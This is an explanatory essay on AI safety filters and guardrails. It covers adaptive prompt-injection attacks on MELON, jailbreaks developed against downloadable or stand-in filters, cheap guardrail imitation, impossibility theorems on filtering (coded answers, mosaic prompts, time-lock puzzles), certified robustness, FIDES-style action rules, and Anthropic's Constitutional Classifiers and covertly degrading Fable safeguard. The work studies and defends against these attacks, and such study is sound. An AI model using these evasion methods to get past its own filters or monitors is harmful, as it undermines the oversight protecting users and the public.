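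This works only if the hidden instructions have the same effect in both runs, and an attacker who doesn't know about the dummy request has no reason to write instructions that don't. Nasr and colleagues measured how much knowing about the defence helps an attacker. Their attack program proposes an injection, observes how the agent responds and revises the injection, for up to 800 queries. Against MELON on the language model Llama-3.3-70B, the program succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any information about the defence, because it found, by chance, injections that took effect only in the real run. When the team simulated an attacker with full knowledge of MELON's paper and code, the program quickly began to target injections of this kind, and its success rate rose to 95%.

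With no defence, the same program succeeded every time. MELON therefore stopped about a quarter of the attacks while it was secret and a twentieth once the attacker knew about it.

The gap of 19 points is only a rough estimate. The test had 80 scenarios, so the two rates correspond to about 61 and 76 successes, and the team reports that results vary a lot between runs. The comparison also covers only Llama. Besides the 95% for Llama, the team gives one success rate with MELON in place for each of the other three models. The fixed attack in the table is a standard template that nobody adapted to MELON.

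| Model | Fixed attack: no defence / MELON | Attack program: no defence / MELON | Median queries to success: no defence / MELON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% / 23% | 100% / 95% | 14 / 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% / 0% | 100% / 89% | 13 / 20 |
| MetaSecAlign (Llama trained to resist injection) | 5% / 0% | 96% / 84% | 37 / 77 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% / 0% | 75% / 71% | 58 / 110 |

MELON had a modest benefit on three of the four models, where it made the attacker send 1.5 to 2 times as many queries. The team also ran a competition without telling participants about the defences. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. But that result comes from one pair of tasks, and on one version of GPT-5 the success rate rose slightly with MELON. Participants still found 69 injections that worked against MELON.

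MELON relied on a secret, so it probably lost more from publication than an ordinary filter would. Even for a defence of this kind, a description may be of little use to attackers without a working system to test attacks on. Nasr and colleagues trained another attack-writing model against Data Sentinel, which also depends on a secret, and gave it the method section of the defence's paper. The model's first attempts still failed, and it became effective only after trying many variations and receiving a score for each.

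### A copy to practise on

An attacker who downloads a filter has a working system to test against. They can see its exact score instead of just "blocked" or "allowed", compute the gradient, and try as many times as their hardware permits without risking an account ban.

Llama Guard 3, a successor to Meta's 2023 filter, is available to download. *DualBreach* (Huang, Xiu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that adjusts a request on the attacker's own computer until both a filter and a language model are likely to let it through. The attack got harmful answers from GPT-4 protected by Llama Guard 3 in 93.67% of cases, compared with 88.33% for the best earlier method.

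Those five points don't measure only the value of having a copy, because DualBreach also starts from a request that a language model has reworded to look innocent, and this rewording works well against filters by itself. The earlier methods had also left little room for improvement.

The number of queries may matter more. DualBreach needed an average of 1.77 queries to the real system for each success, because most of the trial and error had already happened elsewhere. Account bans work only if attackers practise on the company's own service, so they do hardly anything against someone who needs two attempts there instead of twenty.

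### A stand-in for a hidden filter

The largest AI companies don't release the filters that guard their best models, so attackers need a substitute that makes similar mistakes. Research on images suggests they can often find one, since adversarial examples built for one network tend to work on others.

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) attacked a system they had built with one filter for requests and another for answers. Both filters were Gemma 2, an open Google model, given written instructions and a few examples. The test requests came from ClearHarm, a set of requests with no innocent purpose. The best ordinary attack never got through, even with 40 tries per request. The team then built a simpler system around Qwen3, an open model from another company, and developed an attack against it. When they used that attack on the original system, it succeeded on 33% of the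 requests.

This is the largest measured gain of the four. The attack used a general-purpose language model with a short instruction as a stand-in for the target filter, so keeping that filter private would not have prevented the attack. An attacker with a model closely related to the filter could presumably have done better.

Several details make the 33% hard to apply to commercial systems. To save time, the team chose its most promising attacks by testing them against each of the target's filters separately, which an outsider usually can't do. On the other hand, the filters were set to block 15% of harmless requests, far more than most products could tolerate, which should have helped the defence. Most importantly, the output filter checked each answer only when it was complete. McKenzie and colleagues expect the attack to fail against a filter that checks the answer as the model writes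 it, as many filters in current products do.

*Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (2025) tested attacks on Azure Prompt Shield, a commercial Microsoft filter that hides its workings and confidence scores. The researchers used the scores of an openly released detector, Protect AI v2, to guide small changes in wording, then sent the reworded prompts to Azure. Success rates generally rose, but one rewording method gained nothing on jailbreaks. On prompt injections, another method overtook the previous leader, which had succeeded 69.96% of the time.

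An attacker who can't find a suitable stand-in may be able to train one. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) queried ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 and trained an open eight-billion-parameter model to respond as they did. The queries cost less than $85, and they report that the copies matched the originals' rules more than 92% of the time.

The price is impressive, but the copies match the originals less closely than the 92% figure suggests. That figure comes from a multiple-choice test of ethical values. When Yao and colleagues used Llama Guard to rate the harmfulness of answers to jailbreak prompts, ChatGPT averaged 0.025 and its copy 0.201, so the copy let through a good deal that ChatGPT did not. The copies also imitate each service as a whole, because an outsider can't easily tell a filter's block from the model's own refusal. The team never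 used a copy to attack the original, so the study makes cheap copying plausible but doesn't show that it increases attack success.

### Data for a model that writes attacks

Developers who publish a filter often also publish its training or test examples, each labelled harmful or harmless. WildGuard's collection, for example, includes many requests framed as jailbreaks. An attacker could train a language model on such a collection to write similar requests, or to write requests that avoid the patterns the filter has learned to recognise.

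This use has the least evidence of the four. Yao and colleagues trained their copies partly on examples from a set of 5,000 released with Sentinel, a prompt-injection detector, so data from one defence has already helped someone imitate another. But they built imitation filters, not a model that writes attacks.

*SALSA* (2026) describes a model that writes attacks. Its developers trained it on machine-made strings that earlier attacks had appended to harmful requests. It succeeded on 100% of the test requests against three newer language models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters. However, the strings came from research on attacks, not from a published defence, and the targets were language models with no mention of a separate filter. Still, the result suggests that old attack strings remain useful as training data after developers have fixed the models the strings were written for.

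### The case for openness

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. Codebooks get lost and staff change sides, so an army will sooner or later have to replace whatever it keeps secret, and a key is easier to replace than a whole design. Security engineers still work from this principle, and Nasr and colleagues cite it when they assume that an attacker knows how a defence works and has plenty of computing power.

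It suits filters fairly well, because attackers can often learn a filter's secrets through ordinary use. Anyone with an account can send queries, and the spam researchers had already shown that an attacker can evade a filter without learning its weights. A developer who tests a filter only against uninformed attackers measures how well it works before attackers learn those secrets. For MELON on Llama, that would have meant reporting a 76% success rate for an attack that would soon reach 95%.

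Openness also lets outsiders look for weaknesses that the designers missed. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences, including MELON, most of them from published papers. Most of the original teams had reported attack success rates close to zero. Nasr and colleagues urge researchers to release their code and make their defences easy for others to attack by hand. They found little sign that secrecy compensates for a lack of such testing. Of the four stand-alone filters they attacked, PIGuard, which is open, resisted best, and Google's proprietary Model Armor came second.

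Defenders can also train on published attacks. One detector tested by Tehabsim and colleagues missed almost all machine-made strings of the kind *SALSA* learned from, until the team added examples of them. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff at the security company Sangfor gather new jailbreak techniques from research preprints, security forums and other sources, and retrain the company's filter on them. Ming and colleagues complain that few papers on new attacks come with a test set, and they released nine test sets of their own.

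### What is worth hiding

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should assume that attackers know how a system works, but they don't have to publish everything about it. A company can give its testers full details of a filter without publishing them, and Nasr and colleagues recommend that AI companies brief their human attackers in this way. This provides much of the benefit of outside testing, although the company chooses the testers.

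The argument for full publication is also weaker for classifiers than for ciphers, because a classifier has no key. A good cipher remains practically unbreakable when only the key is secret, because there are far too many possible keys to try. Once a classifier's design, weights and threshold are all public, an attacker has nothing left to guess and can search in private, indefinitely, for texts that the classifier misses.

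Defenders can judge each detail of a defence by how much it helps an attacker and how easily they could replace it. A filter's weights help a great deal because they let an attacker practise on an exact copy. Defenders cannot recall the weights after release, and replacing them means training a new filter. McKenzie and colleagues advise companies not to release the filters they rely on, or closely related ones, and to train those filters on private data so that they differ from anything an attacker can download. They give the same warning about public moderation services, which let an attacker query a filter separately from the model it protects.

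By contrast, an operator can change a threshold in a minute, but it has only about a hundred meaningfully different settings. An attacker with an exact copy of the filter could identify the one in use from about seven verdicts, so hiding the threshold adds little protection unless the operator also hides the weights.

Anyone can copy a working attack string once it is published, and the developer usually can't block it before other people have used it. Anthropic's proposed scale for jailbreak severity reflects this concern, because a technique counts as more severe if it is already widely available online. Instead of publishing the string, researchers can describe the type of attack and its success rate and send the string to the developer, but then other defenders can't train on it. Defenders need many varied examples more than they need the one string that works on today's product, so releasing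 the strings after the fix is a reasonable compromise, though *SALSA* suggests that even this has a drawback.

Rewording MELON's dummy request takes no effort, but it probably wouldn't stop the injections that the informed attacker found, because they depend on the second run being a summary. That was the secret that mattered, and it is part of the design. A version that drew its dummy task at random from a large and varied collection would come closer to having a key, meaning a secret that is easy to replace, provided that attackers couldn't find a single trick that worked against the whole collection.

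Hiding which layer blocked a request seems well worth doing. McKenzie and colleagues also attacked their system assuming the attacker can see this, which lets the attacker defeat the layers one at a time. Success rose to 71%, compared with 33% for the attack developed on the stand-in. The 71% attack also trained directly on the target and used 507 hours on a high-end AI chip instead of 15, so that information doesn't explain the whole difference. The attack would also have been far more conspicuous, since each search against the input filter alone took at least 16,000 queries.

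In 2025, attackers could see directly which layer had blocked a request to Claude Opus 4, and could infer it for GPT-5 from indirect signs. A system can hide this by wording every refusal alike and sending blocked requests through the remaining stages anyway, so that response time doesn't reveal where they were blocked. This takes little extra computing power, because only blocked requests need it. But it also hides the information from harmless users, who want to know what blocked their requests and why.

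### Anthropic's invisible safeguard

This conflict became public in June 2026. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (training a rival model on Fable's answers). It promised to tell users whenever one of these classifiers sent their request to the weaker Opus 4.8. The system card also described a safeguard that worked differently and covered requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them.

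A forum post, *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, quotes the passage. Fable would still answer such requests, but the system would make it less effective without telling the user, for instance by altering the prompt or the model's internal activity. Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and the company argued that enforcing the ban would avoid helping those most willing to break it.

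The policy drew a furious reaction. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called it "appalling", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Critics objected that academics could no longer test the model reliably, because they couldn't tell whether a poor result came from the model or from the hidden safeguard. A customer whose harmless request set off the safeguard would pay for a bad answer and have no reason to complain to Anthropic.

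Anthropic backed down within two days, and a spokesperson apologised, telling Fortune (2026) that the company had made "the wrong tradeoff". The restriction itself stayed, as Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* points out. But flagged requests would now visibly go to Opus 4.8, and developers using the model through their own software would receive a reason for each refusal.

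Anthropic gave its own explanation on X on 11 June, from its developer account. "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", it wrote (quoted in Willison, 2026), and making them robust takes time. It said invisible safeguards could be targeted more narrowly, with very few false positives, so it could release the model sooner. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* (frb1) reproduces the full post, which adds that visibility makes the safeguards "easier to work around", so keeping them robust would mean more false positives until the classifiers improved.

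The reasoning is sound. Someone who searches for a way past a filter by trial and error has to know which trials worked, and a visible fallback shows them each time. With a quietly weakened reply, the attacker has to judge whether it is worse than Fable's best, which is hard for a person who needed Fable's help in the first place. Being honest with users about the fallback therefore requires a wider safety margin if it lets attackers find the exact boundary. However, the post gives no figures for how much easier the bypass becomes or how many more harmless requests the visible version blocks.

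Anthropic disclosed in the system card that the safeguard existed and roughly how it worked, so Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't settle this dispute. But the company hid the verdict on each request, which, unlike hiding weights, prevents anyone outside from checking its error rate. The 0.03% was an estimate of how often the safeguard would act, and users could not find out how many of those cases were mistakes.

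Visible blocks let users report mistakes. In the same post, Anthropic asked users to report them and said it uses the reports to tune its classifiers, so the extra false positives that come with visibility can shrink over time. Anthropic later narrowed Fable's visible biology classifier, which had blocked almost every biology question at launch.

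## What can be proved about a filter, 2023 to 2026

Reports from users improve a filter only on inputs that somebody has already tried. A mathematical proof could also cover untried inputs, so a company could guarantee what its filter will do instead of reporting test results. Since 2023, researchers have proved that the broadest guarantees are impossible and that a few narrow ones are possible.

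A filter that blocks everything never misses an attack. The impossibility theorems therefore concern filters that must also let harmless text through.

### What a program will do

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) started with computer programs written by language models, where the harm lies in what a program does when someone runs it. They applied Rice's theorem (1953), by which no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

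No filter can always tell whether a program will delete a user's files. Suppose one could. Take any program that deletes nothing and add a deletion command at the end. The new program deletes files only if the original one eventually finishes, so the filter could also tell whether any such program finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this in general. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no finite blacklist can block every program that behaves in a given way, because there are infinitely many of them.

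Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) generalised this in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. If a model can produce every possible text, a perfect filter exists exactly when some algorithm can decide whether any given text breaks the policy. If no algorithm can, every filter misclassifies infinitely many texts.

The theorem counts texts without regard to how often anyone writes them, so it is less serious than it sounds. Amer and colleagues also prove that, for any fixed pattern of use, some filter blocks every forbidden text and almost never blocks a permitted one. It allows only a finite list of permitted texts that make up nearly all the traffic, though no algorithm can compile such lists in general. Glukhov and colleagues concede that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited. Antivirus software is still useful, even though computer scientists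 have known since the 1980s that no algorithm can recognise every virus.

### Codes and mosaics

Glukhov and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem, for texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can rewrite its answer in any code the user specifies. It also assumes that a coded answer is forbidden if the original is forbidden and the user can decode it, which seems fair, since the user ends up with the same information.

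The filter in this theorem receives only the answer, with no information about which codes the user can undo. Suppose it forbids some texts and allows others, including a shopping list. Some code turns a forbidden text into exactly that list. Because the user might be able to undo this code, the filter must forbid the list too. The same argument applies to every other allowed text, so the filter must forbid everything or allow everything.

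The theorem's weak point is the code. Attackers usually don't know in advance which answers a filter allows, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, so they would have to use a general-purpose code. Many of those produce gibberish, which a filter can block. The theorem also doesn't cover a filter that reads the request together with the answer, which might detect the instruction to use a code.

Even a filter that judged every text correctly could fail, because a user can combine harmless pieces into a harmful whole. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. For example, a user could ask for the parts of a malicious program in separate conversations, each part having ordinary uses, and then assemble them.

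In the extreme case, an attacker could extract any text through a filter that allows just two different answers, at one bit per conversation. A page of 2,000 characters would take about 16,000 conversations, which account monitoring ought to detect. More realistic mosaics need fewer requests, but they help a competent attacker much more than a novice because the user must know how to divide the task and combine the results. Glukhov and colleagues recommend user monitoring and access controls, which don't depend on judging each text separately.

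### A filter with less time than its model

A filter has to use little computing time because it runs on every message. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that a filter can fail when it has much less computing time than the model it protects.

Their main theorem starts from any source of varied, innocent prompts. It says that there exist a language model and a way of writing harmful prompts for it such that no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The filter may query the model in training but can't look inside it. The theorem also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are locked messages that anyone can open, but only after a set amount of computation. The usual design relies on calculating

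r^(2^t) mod n

where r is a random number, n is the product of two large primes, and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut. Everyone else, as far as cryptographers know, has to square the number t times in a row, and extra computers don't help because each step needs the result of the previous one.

In the proof, the attacker chooses t so that the model has time to open the puzzle and the filter doesn't. The locked request looks like a string of random digits. A program that writes prompts uses random digits to choose among plausible next words, so the attacker gives it the locked request as those digits. The resulting prompt reads as harmless, and no program that lacks the time to open the puzzle can distinguish it from an ordinary one. The model then recovers the digits from the wording, opens the puzzle and obeys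 the request.

No ordinary chatbot does that last part. Ball and colleagues built their imaginary model for the purpose and concede that its behaviour may be contrived. They have ruled out a universal method for making any model safe from the outside, however untrustworthy, but haven't proved that the filter on a particular product must fail. An attacker who faces an ordinary model can't use their construction. The theorem doesn't apply to probes, because they read the model's internal activity. It also doesn't apply to a filter with as much computing time as the model, though Ball and colleagues ask how anyone would then align the filter. It does apply to a cascade, because the slower check reads only what the fast one flags.

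A second theorem covers filters that read answers, even those that run for longer than the model. No efficient program can solve its puzzle, and an answer counts as harmful because of what the puzzle hides. A human reader with an ordinary computer couldn't solve it either, so the theorem has little bearing on recipes for weapons. It applies to plans whose harm appears only when someone carries them out, such as a business plan that subtly steers a company away from certain kinds of client.

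The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstates what the theorems prove. The article also reports that other researchers got forbidden answers out of Google Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok by exploiting a gap between what the filter and the model could understand. Ball and colleagues defend contrived constructions by citing a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts, which exploited a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical edge case.

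### Certificates for images

These theorems leave room for a proof about a limited set of inputs, known as a certificate. The best-known kind comes from image recognition. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, made many copies of an image, added random noise to each, and took the label that the classifier gave most often. They proved that no change to the image smaller than a certain radius R can alter the result. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) gives the radius as

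R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

σ is the strength of the noise, p_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and p_B is the probability that it gets the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, then R is 0.64.

The method works because two similar images produce nearly the same collection of noisy copies, so a small change can shift only a few votes. The certificate holds however the attacker found the change, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

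Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against changes smaller than 0.5. They measure a change by taking the square root of the sum of the squared differences in pixel values. A change of 0.5 is enough to shift one colour value in one pixel by half its range, or all 150,000 values in a standard image by about a third of a brightness step each, so the guarantee covers only very small changes.

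### Distance between texts

Researchers measure changes to text by counting edits, because text has no equivalent of the small brightness changes possible in images. *AdaptDel* (2025) uses edit distance, the smallest number of deletions, insertions and substitutions that turns one text into another. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) applies the idea to jailbreaks, and its radius is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) an attacker may change.

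Edit distance is a poor measure of a change in meaning. Deleting one word from "this medicine is not safe for children" reverses its meaning, while translating the sentence into Welsh changes every word but preserves the meaning. A certificate for up to three edits would force the classifier to treat the sentence and its opposite alike, and would not cover the Welsh translation. *CluCERT* (2025) smooths a classifier by swapping in words of similar meaning, which handles small edits that reverse the meaning better than large ones that preserve it. A jailbreaker who puts a request inside a story changes far more than a few words. Robust training for text had the same problem.

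### A harmful region inside the classifier

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, avoided measuring distance between texts altogether. A classifier converts each text into a long list of numbers, x₁ to x_d, and its last layer computes the score from them:

score = s(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b)

The weights w and the constant b are fixed after training, and s squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the order. Each text is thus a point in a space with d dimensions. Kezins and colleagues took 10,000 harmful texts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written hate speech, found their points, and drew a box around them. They defined everything inside the box as harmful. (They first rotated the axes to make the box fit tightly, which doesn't affect the scores.)

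A box contains infinitely many points, but only its worst corner needs checking. If the box runs from l_i to u_i in dimension i, the lowest possible sum is

min(w₁l₁, w₁u₁) + … + min(w_d l_d, w_d u_d) + b

The lowest-scoring point in the box is the corner that takes the low end of each range where the weight is positive and the high end where it is negative. If this corner scores above the threshold, so does every other point in the box, including those for texts nobody has written yet.

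The team trained three classifiers, built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and checked each at two thresholds. The balanced threshold gave the best trade-off between false positives and false negatives on a test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts. The strict threshold was low enough to catch all 100 harmful texts. Every box failed at both thresholds, as did the sets of smaller boxes the team drew around clusters of points.

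They then tried describing the harmful points with one or more bell curves instead of a box, and calculated how much of the curves' total probability lay above the threshold.

| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every point in the box above the threshold? | No | No | No |
| Bell curves above the balanced threshold | 55% | 90% | 80% |
| Harmful test texts caught there | 86% | 85% | 100% |
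| Harmless test texts blocked there | 6% | 25% | 3% |
| Bell curves above the strict threshold | 100% | 98% | 80% |
| Harmless test texts blocked there | 59% | 83% | 3% |

(For Llama, the two thresholds are the same.)

Running the classifiers on the 10,000 texts would have exposed the same misses as the failed boxes. Some of the texts scored as low as 0.002, so a single box drawn around all of them was bound to fail. A failing corner also can't be turned back into a text, so an engineer can't see what to fix.

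The percentages don't reflect the classifiers' quality either. GPT-2 has the best figure at the balanced threshold but made the most mistakes on the test texts. BERT reaches 100% only at a threshold that blocks more than half of harmless texts. Its 55% is far below the 86% of harmful texts it caught in the test, possibly because a single bell curve describes its harmful points badly.

Even a box that passed would have left two large gaps. It would cover only the kind of harm in the examples, so a box built from hate speech would give no guarantee about weapons. The proof also checks only the last layer, so it guarantees that a text is blocked if its point lies in the box, but not that a harmful text's point lies there. A jailbreak can work by moving the point out of the box, and Kezins and colleagues say they offer no guarantee about the much larger part of the classifier that determines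 where the point lies. Llama's single box contained the points of only 23% of harmful new texts.

### Rules about actions

Guarantees are easier to give about actions than about words. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a ban on named actions perfectly if it sees every action and can stop each one. No filter can always determine from a program's text whether the program will delete files, but a monitor doesn't need to predict this because it can block the deletion when the program attempts it.

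*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, 2025) applies this kind of thinking to prompt injection. It was one of the first major papers to defend agents through their design. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that shows in detail how fixed rules can work.

FIDES labels each piece of data with whether it comes from a trusted source and who may read it. Anything derived from several pieces inherits the stricter labels. If Ann and Bob may read one document, and Bob and Carol another, only Bob may read a summary of both. Before the agent uses a tool, ordinary code checks the labels. It allows an important action only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it, and it allows a message only if every recipient may read the contents. A malicious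 email can still fool the language model, but the code will block it from sending the user's files to a stranger.

If applied crudely, these rules would stop an agent from doing much after it had read one email. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text from the model that plans the work. A second model, which has no tools, reads the text instead. Its answer can be restricted to yes or no, which limits an attacker's influence on the plan to at most one bit.

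Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks and injection attacks, with GPT-4o as the language model. Against an ordinary agent, 152 injections succeeded. With the rules in force, none did, after the team excluded cases that the benchmark miscounted or the rules allowed by design. Even without an attack, the rules stopped the agent from completing many legitimate tasks.

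| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

A stronger model recovers some of the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

The guarantee depends on correct labels. In the test, the team marked every field that the benchmark uses for an attack as untrusted, but a real company would have no list of such fields. An observer may still learn something from which tools the agent uses, or in what order, and a malicious email can still make the second model write a false summary.

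FIDES also assumes that the user is trustworthy, so it does not address jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. When somebody asks a chatbot a chemistry question, the answer goes to the person who asked, as it should, and any danger lies in what the answer means and what that person does with it. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor does not help here, because if the forbidden act is delivering a certain kind of text, the monitor must first classify the text, which is the original problem.

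Answers have limited length, so a complete list of the dangerous ones exists in principle, and undecidability isn't strictly the obstacle. But nobody can write the list, because the same reaction may be useful to both a drug company and a poisoner. A company can still exactly enforce a fixed rule that bans chemistry altogether, restricts the chatbot to answers approved in advance, or admits only vetted users. Any of these rules makes the chatbot much less useful, and none of them determines whether a particular answer is dangerous.

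### Whether a filter is a security boundary

Security engineers want a boundary to hold whatever the attacker sends. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that defences against prompt injection don't meet this standard. The article compares them with the fix for SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Developers can stop that attack with queries that keep the user's text separate from the commands, so the database never executes the text, however it is worded. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token from all the text it is given, and an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

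The argument against relying on a filter is strongest when designers give an agent more access because they trust the filter. If they believe it will stop injections, they may let the agent use a mailbox and a bank account, and a single missed injection is then enough for an attacker to misuse that access. In the AgentDojo tests, the best probabilistic defence still let 20 injections through. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker can take control of the model and to limit what the model can do. An agent reading a stranger's email should have no more privileges than the stranger. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

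Amer and colleagues make the same point with a formula:

expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the share of uses that come from an attacker, σ is the attacker's chance of getting a forbidden answer past the filter, and λ is the minimum cost of such an answer. If one use in 100,000 is an attack, one attack in ten succeeds, and each success costs $10 million, the expected loss is at least $10 per use. The formula does not include the filter's average error on ordinary traffic.

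The reply is that σ and α are still worth reducing. NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems* presents this view, although the proof it describes is another impossibility result. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, the US standards institute, adapted Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that no finite set of guardrails withstands every prompt. Vassilev concludes that defenders should keep searching for weaknesses, keep updating and limit the damage from each breach, until finding a new exploit takes more resources than attackers have.

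The two sides' positions are closer than their slogans. David C also recommends making injection harder and logging failed attempts, because attackers usually need several tries to perfect an attack. For agents, fixed limits on actions are available and should come first, with a filter as an extra layer. For dangerous answers, nobody has a fixed limit that would still let the chatbot discuss the subject with the public, so much of the protection has to come from the time and money an attacker must spend to get past the filter. None of the theorems includes a figure for either, and the only way to get one is to have skilled people attack the filter and record how much time and money they spend.

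## Classifiers trained from written rules, 2025 to early 2026

In January 2025, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described a filter that 183 people had spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get past, for prizes of up to $15,000. The team cared most about universal jailbreaks, because making a weapon takes many steps and a novice, who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, needs reliable help with nearly every step.

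### From rules to training examples

The method starts with a constitution, a list of written rules about what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed list includes common medicines, household products and high-school chemistry. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not. The allowed list is essential for keeping false positives down, because a classifier whose only training examples of chemistry were harmful could easily learn to flag chemistry in general.

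A language model then writes the training data. Sharma and colleagues used a version of Claude that had not been trained to refuse requests, since an ordinary version would decline much of the work. It wrote requests in every category of the constitution, followed by harmful and harmless answers to each. A second model removed any refusals from the answers, because a refusal labelled as a harmful answer would mistrain the classifier.

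The next step, augmentation, varied the examples without changing their meaning. Programs translated them, paraphrased them and wrapped them in known jailbreak styles, often in combination. This partly offset the lack of variety in synthetic text. The team also had a model devise new attacks from descriptions of known jailbreak techniques, and added these attacks to the training data. Contractors supplied a pool of ordinary harmless text.

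Finally, the team trained language models as classifiers on all this data. At a fixed false positive rate, detection generally improved with larger classifiers, more data and more kinds of rewriting.

Rules written in plain language are quick to change. A company that wants to cover a new danger, or to stop blocking a harmless subject as Anthropic later did with Fable 5's biology classifier, edits the rules, generates new examples and retrains. It doesn't have to wait for people to label thousands of texts.

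### Scoring an unfinished answer

The 2025 system had an input classifier for requests and an output classifier for answers. The input classifier read the whole request before the model started to reply. It learned to block harmful requests. It also learned to block attempts to agree on a code with the model, because a coded answer could get past the output classifier.

The output classifier had a harder job. Chatbot users see an answer as the model writes it, so the classifier has to score the text after every token without knowing how the answer will end. But each training example has only one label, for the complete answer. If z is the classifier's raw score after a given token and σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, Sharma and colleagues trained the classifier to match the label with

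prediction = (1 − ω) × σ(z) + ω × (highest σ(z) so far)

At the start of training ω is 0, so every token contributes to the learning, which keeps training stable. Over the first three-quarters of training ω rises to 1, after which only the highest score so far counts. This matches how the system works in use, where a later, lower score can't undo a block. If the threshold is 0.7 and the scores run 0.1, 0.8, 0.3, the answer stops at the second token.

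An answer can reveal something dangerous before the classifier's score passes the threshold. To measure how often this happened, the team cut 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts at the point where the classifier would have stopped them, and had a language model judge the text before the cut. In 117 cases (1.17%), the user would already have seen harmful information.

### Three tests of different systems

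Anthropic tested the method in three ways, and the results are easy to mix up because the systems and the attackers differed.

| | Bug bounty on a prototype | Automated evaluation | Public challenge, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 183 active participants | A program combining known techniques | 339 people who passed at least one question |
| Effort | Over 3,000 hours | 10,000 prompts | About 3,700 hours |
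| Goal | Answers to ten questions | Answers to ten questions | Answers to eight questions |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Success cut from 86% to 4.4% | One universal jailbreak |

The bounty, run with the security company HackerOne, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants knew how the system was built. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave. For most of the programme, participants could resubmit after learning which answers had passed. None of the 113 reports contained answers that counted for all ten questions, and nine had them for more than six. Payouts totalled $95,000.

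Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because an attack that works on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. The partial results show such gaps. Four reports described successful attacks on the hardest question, and more than thirty described successful attacks on the easiest. When the team counted only answers at least as detailed as an unguarded model's, the most successful participant still got answers to six of the ten questions by combining several attacks.

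Some of these successes came more from how answers were scored than from the attack itself. Participants often reworded a dangerous question until it was nearly harmless, or got the model to write so much that some of the text matched the marking scheme. One report that first looked like a universal jailbreak came from a fault in the software around the classifier, which kept sending up to 128 tokens after a block.

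The more serious problem with the bounty result is that the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which is too much for any company to sell. The 3,000 hours of testing therefore show that a very strict filter is hard to beat, but give little evidence about one that people could use.

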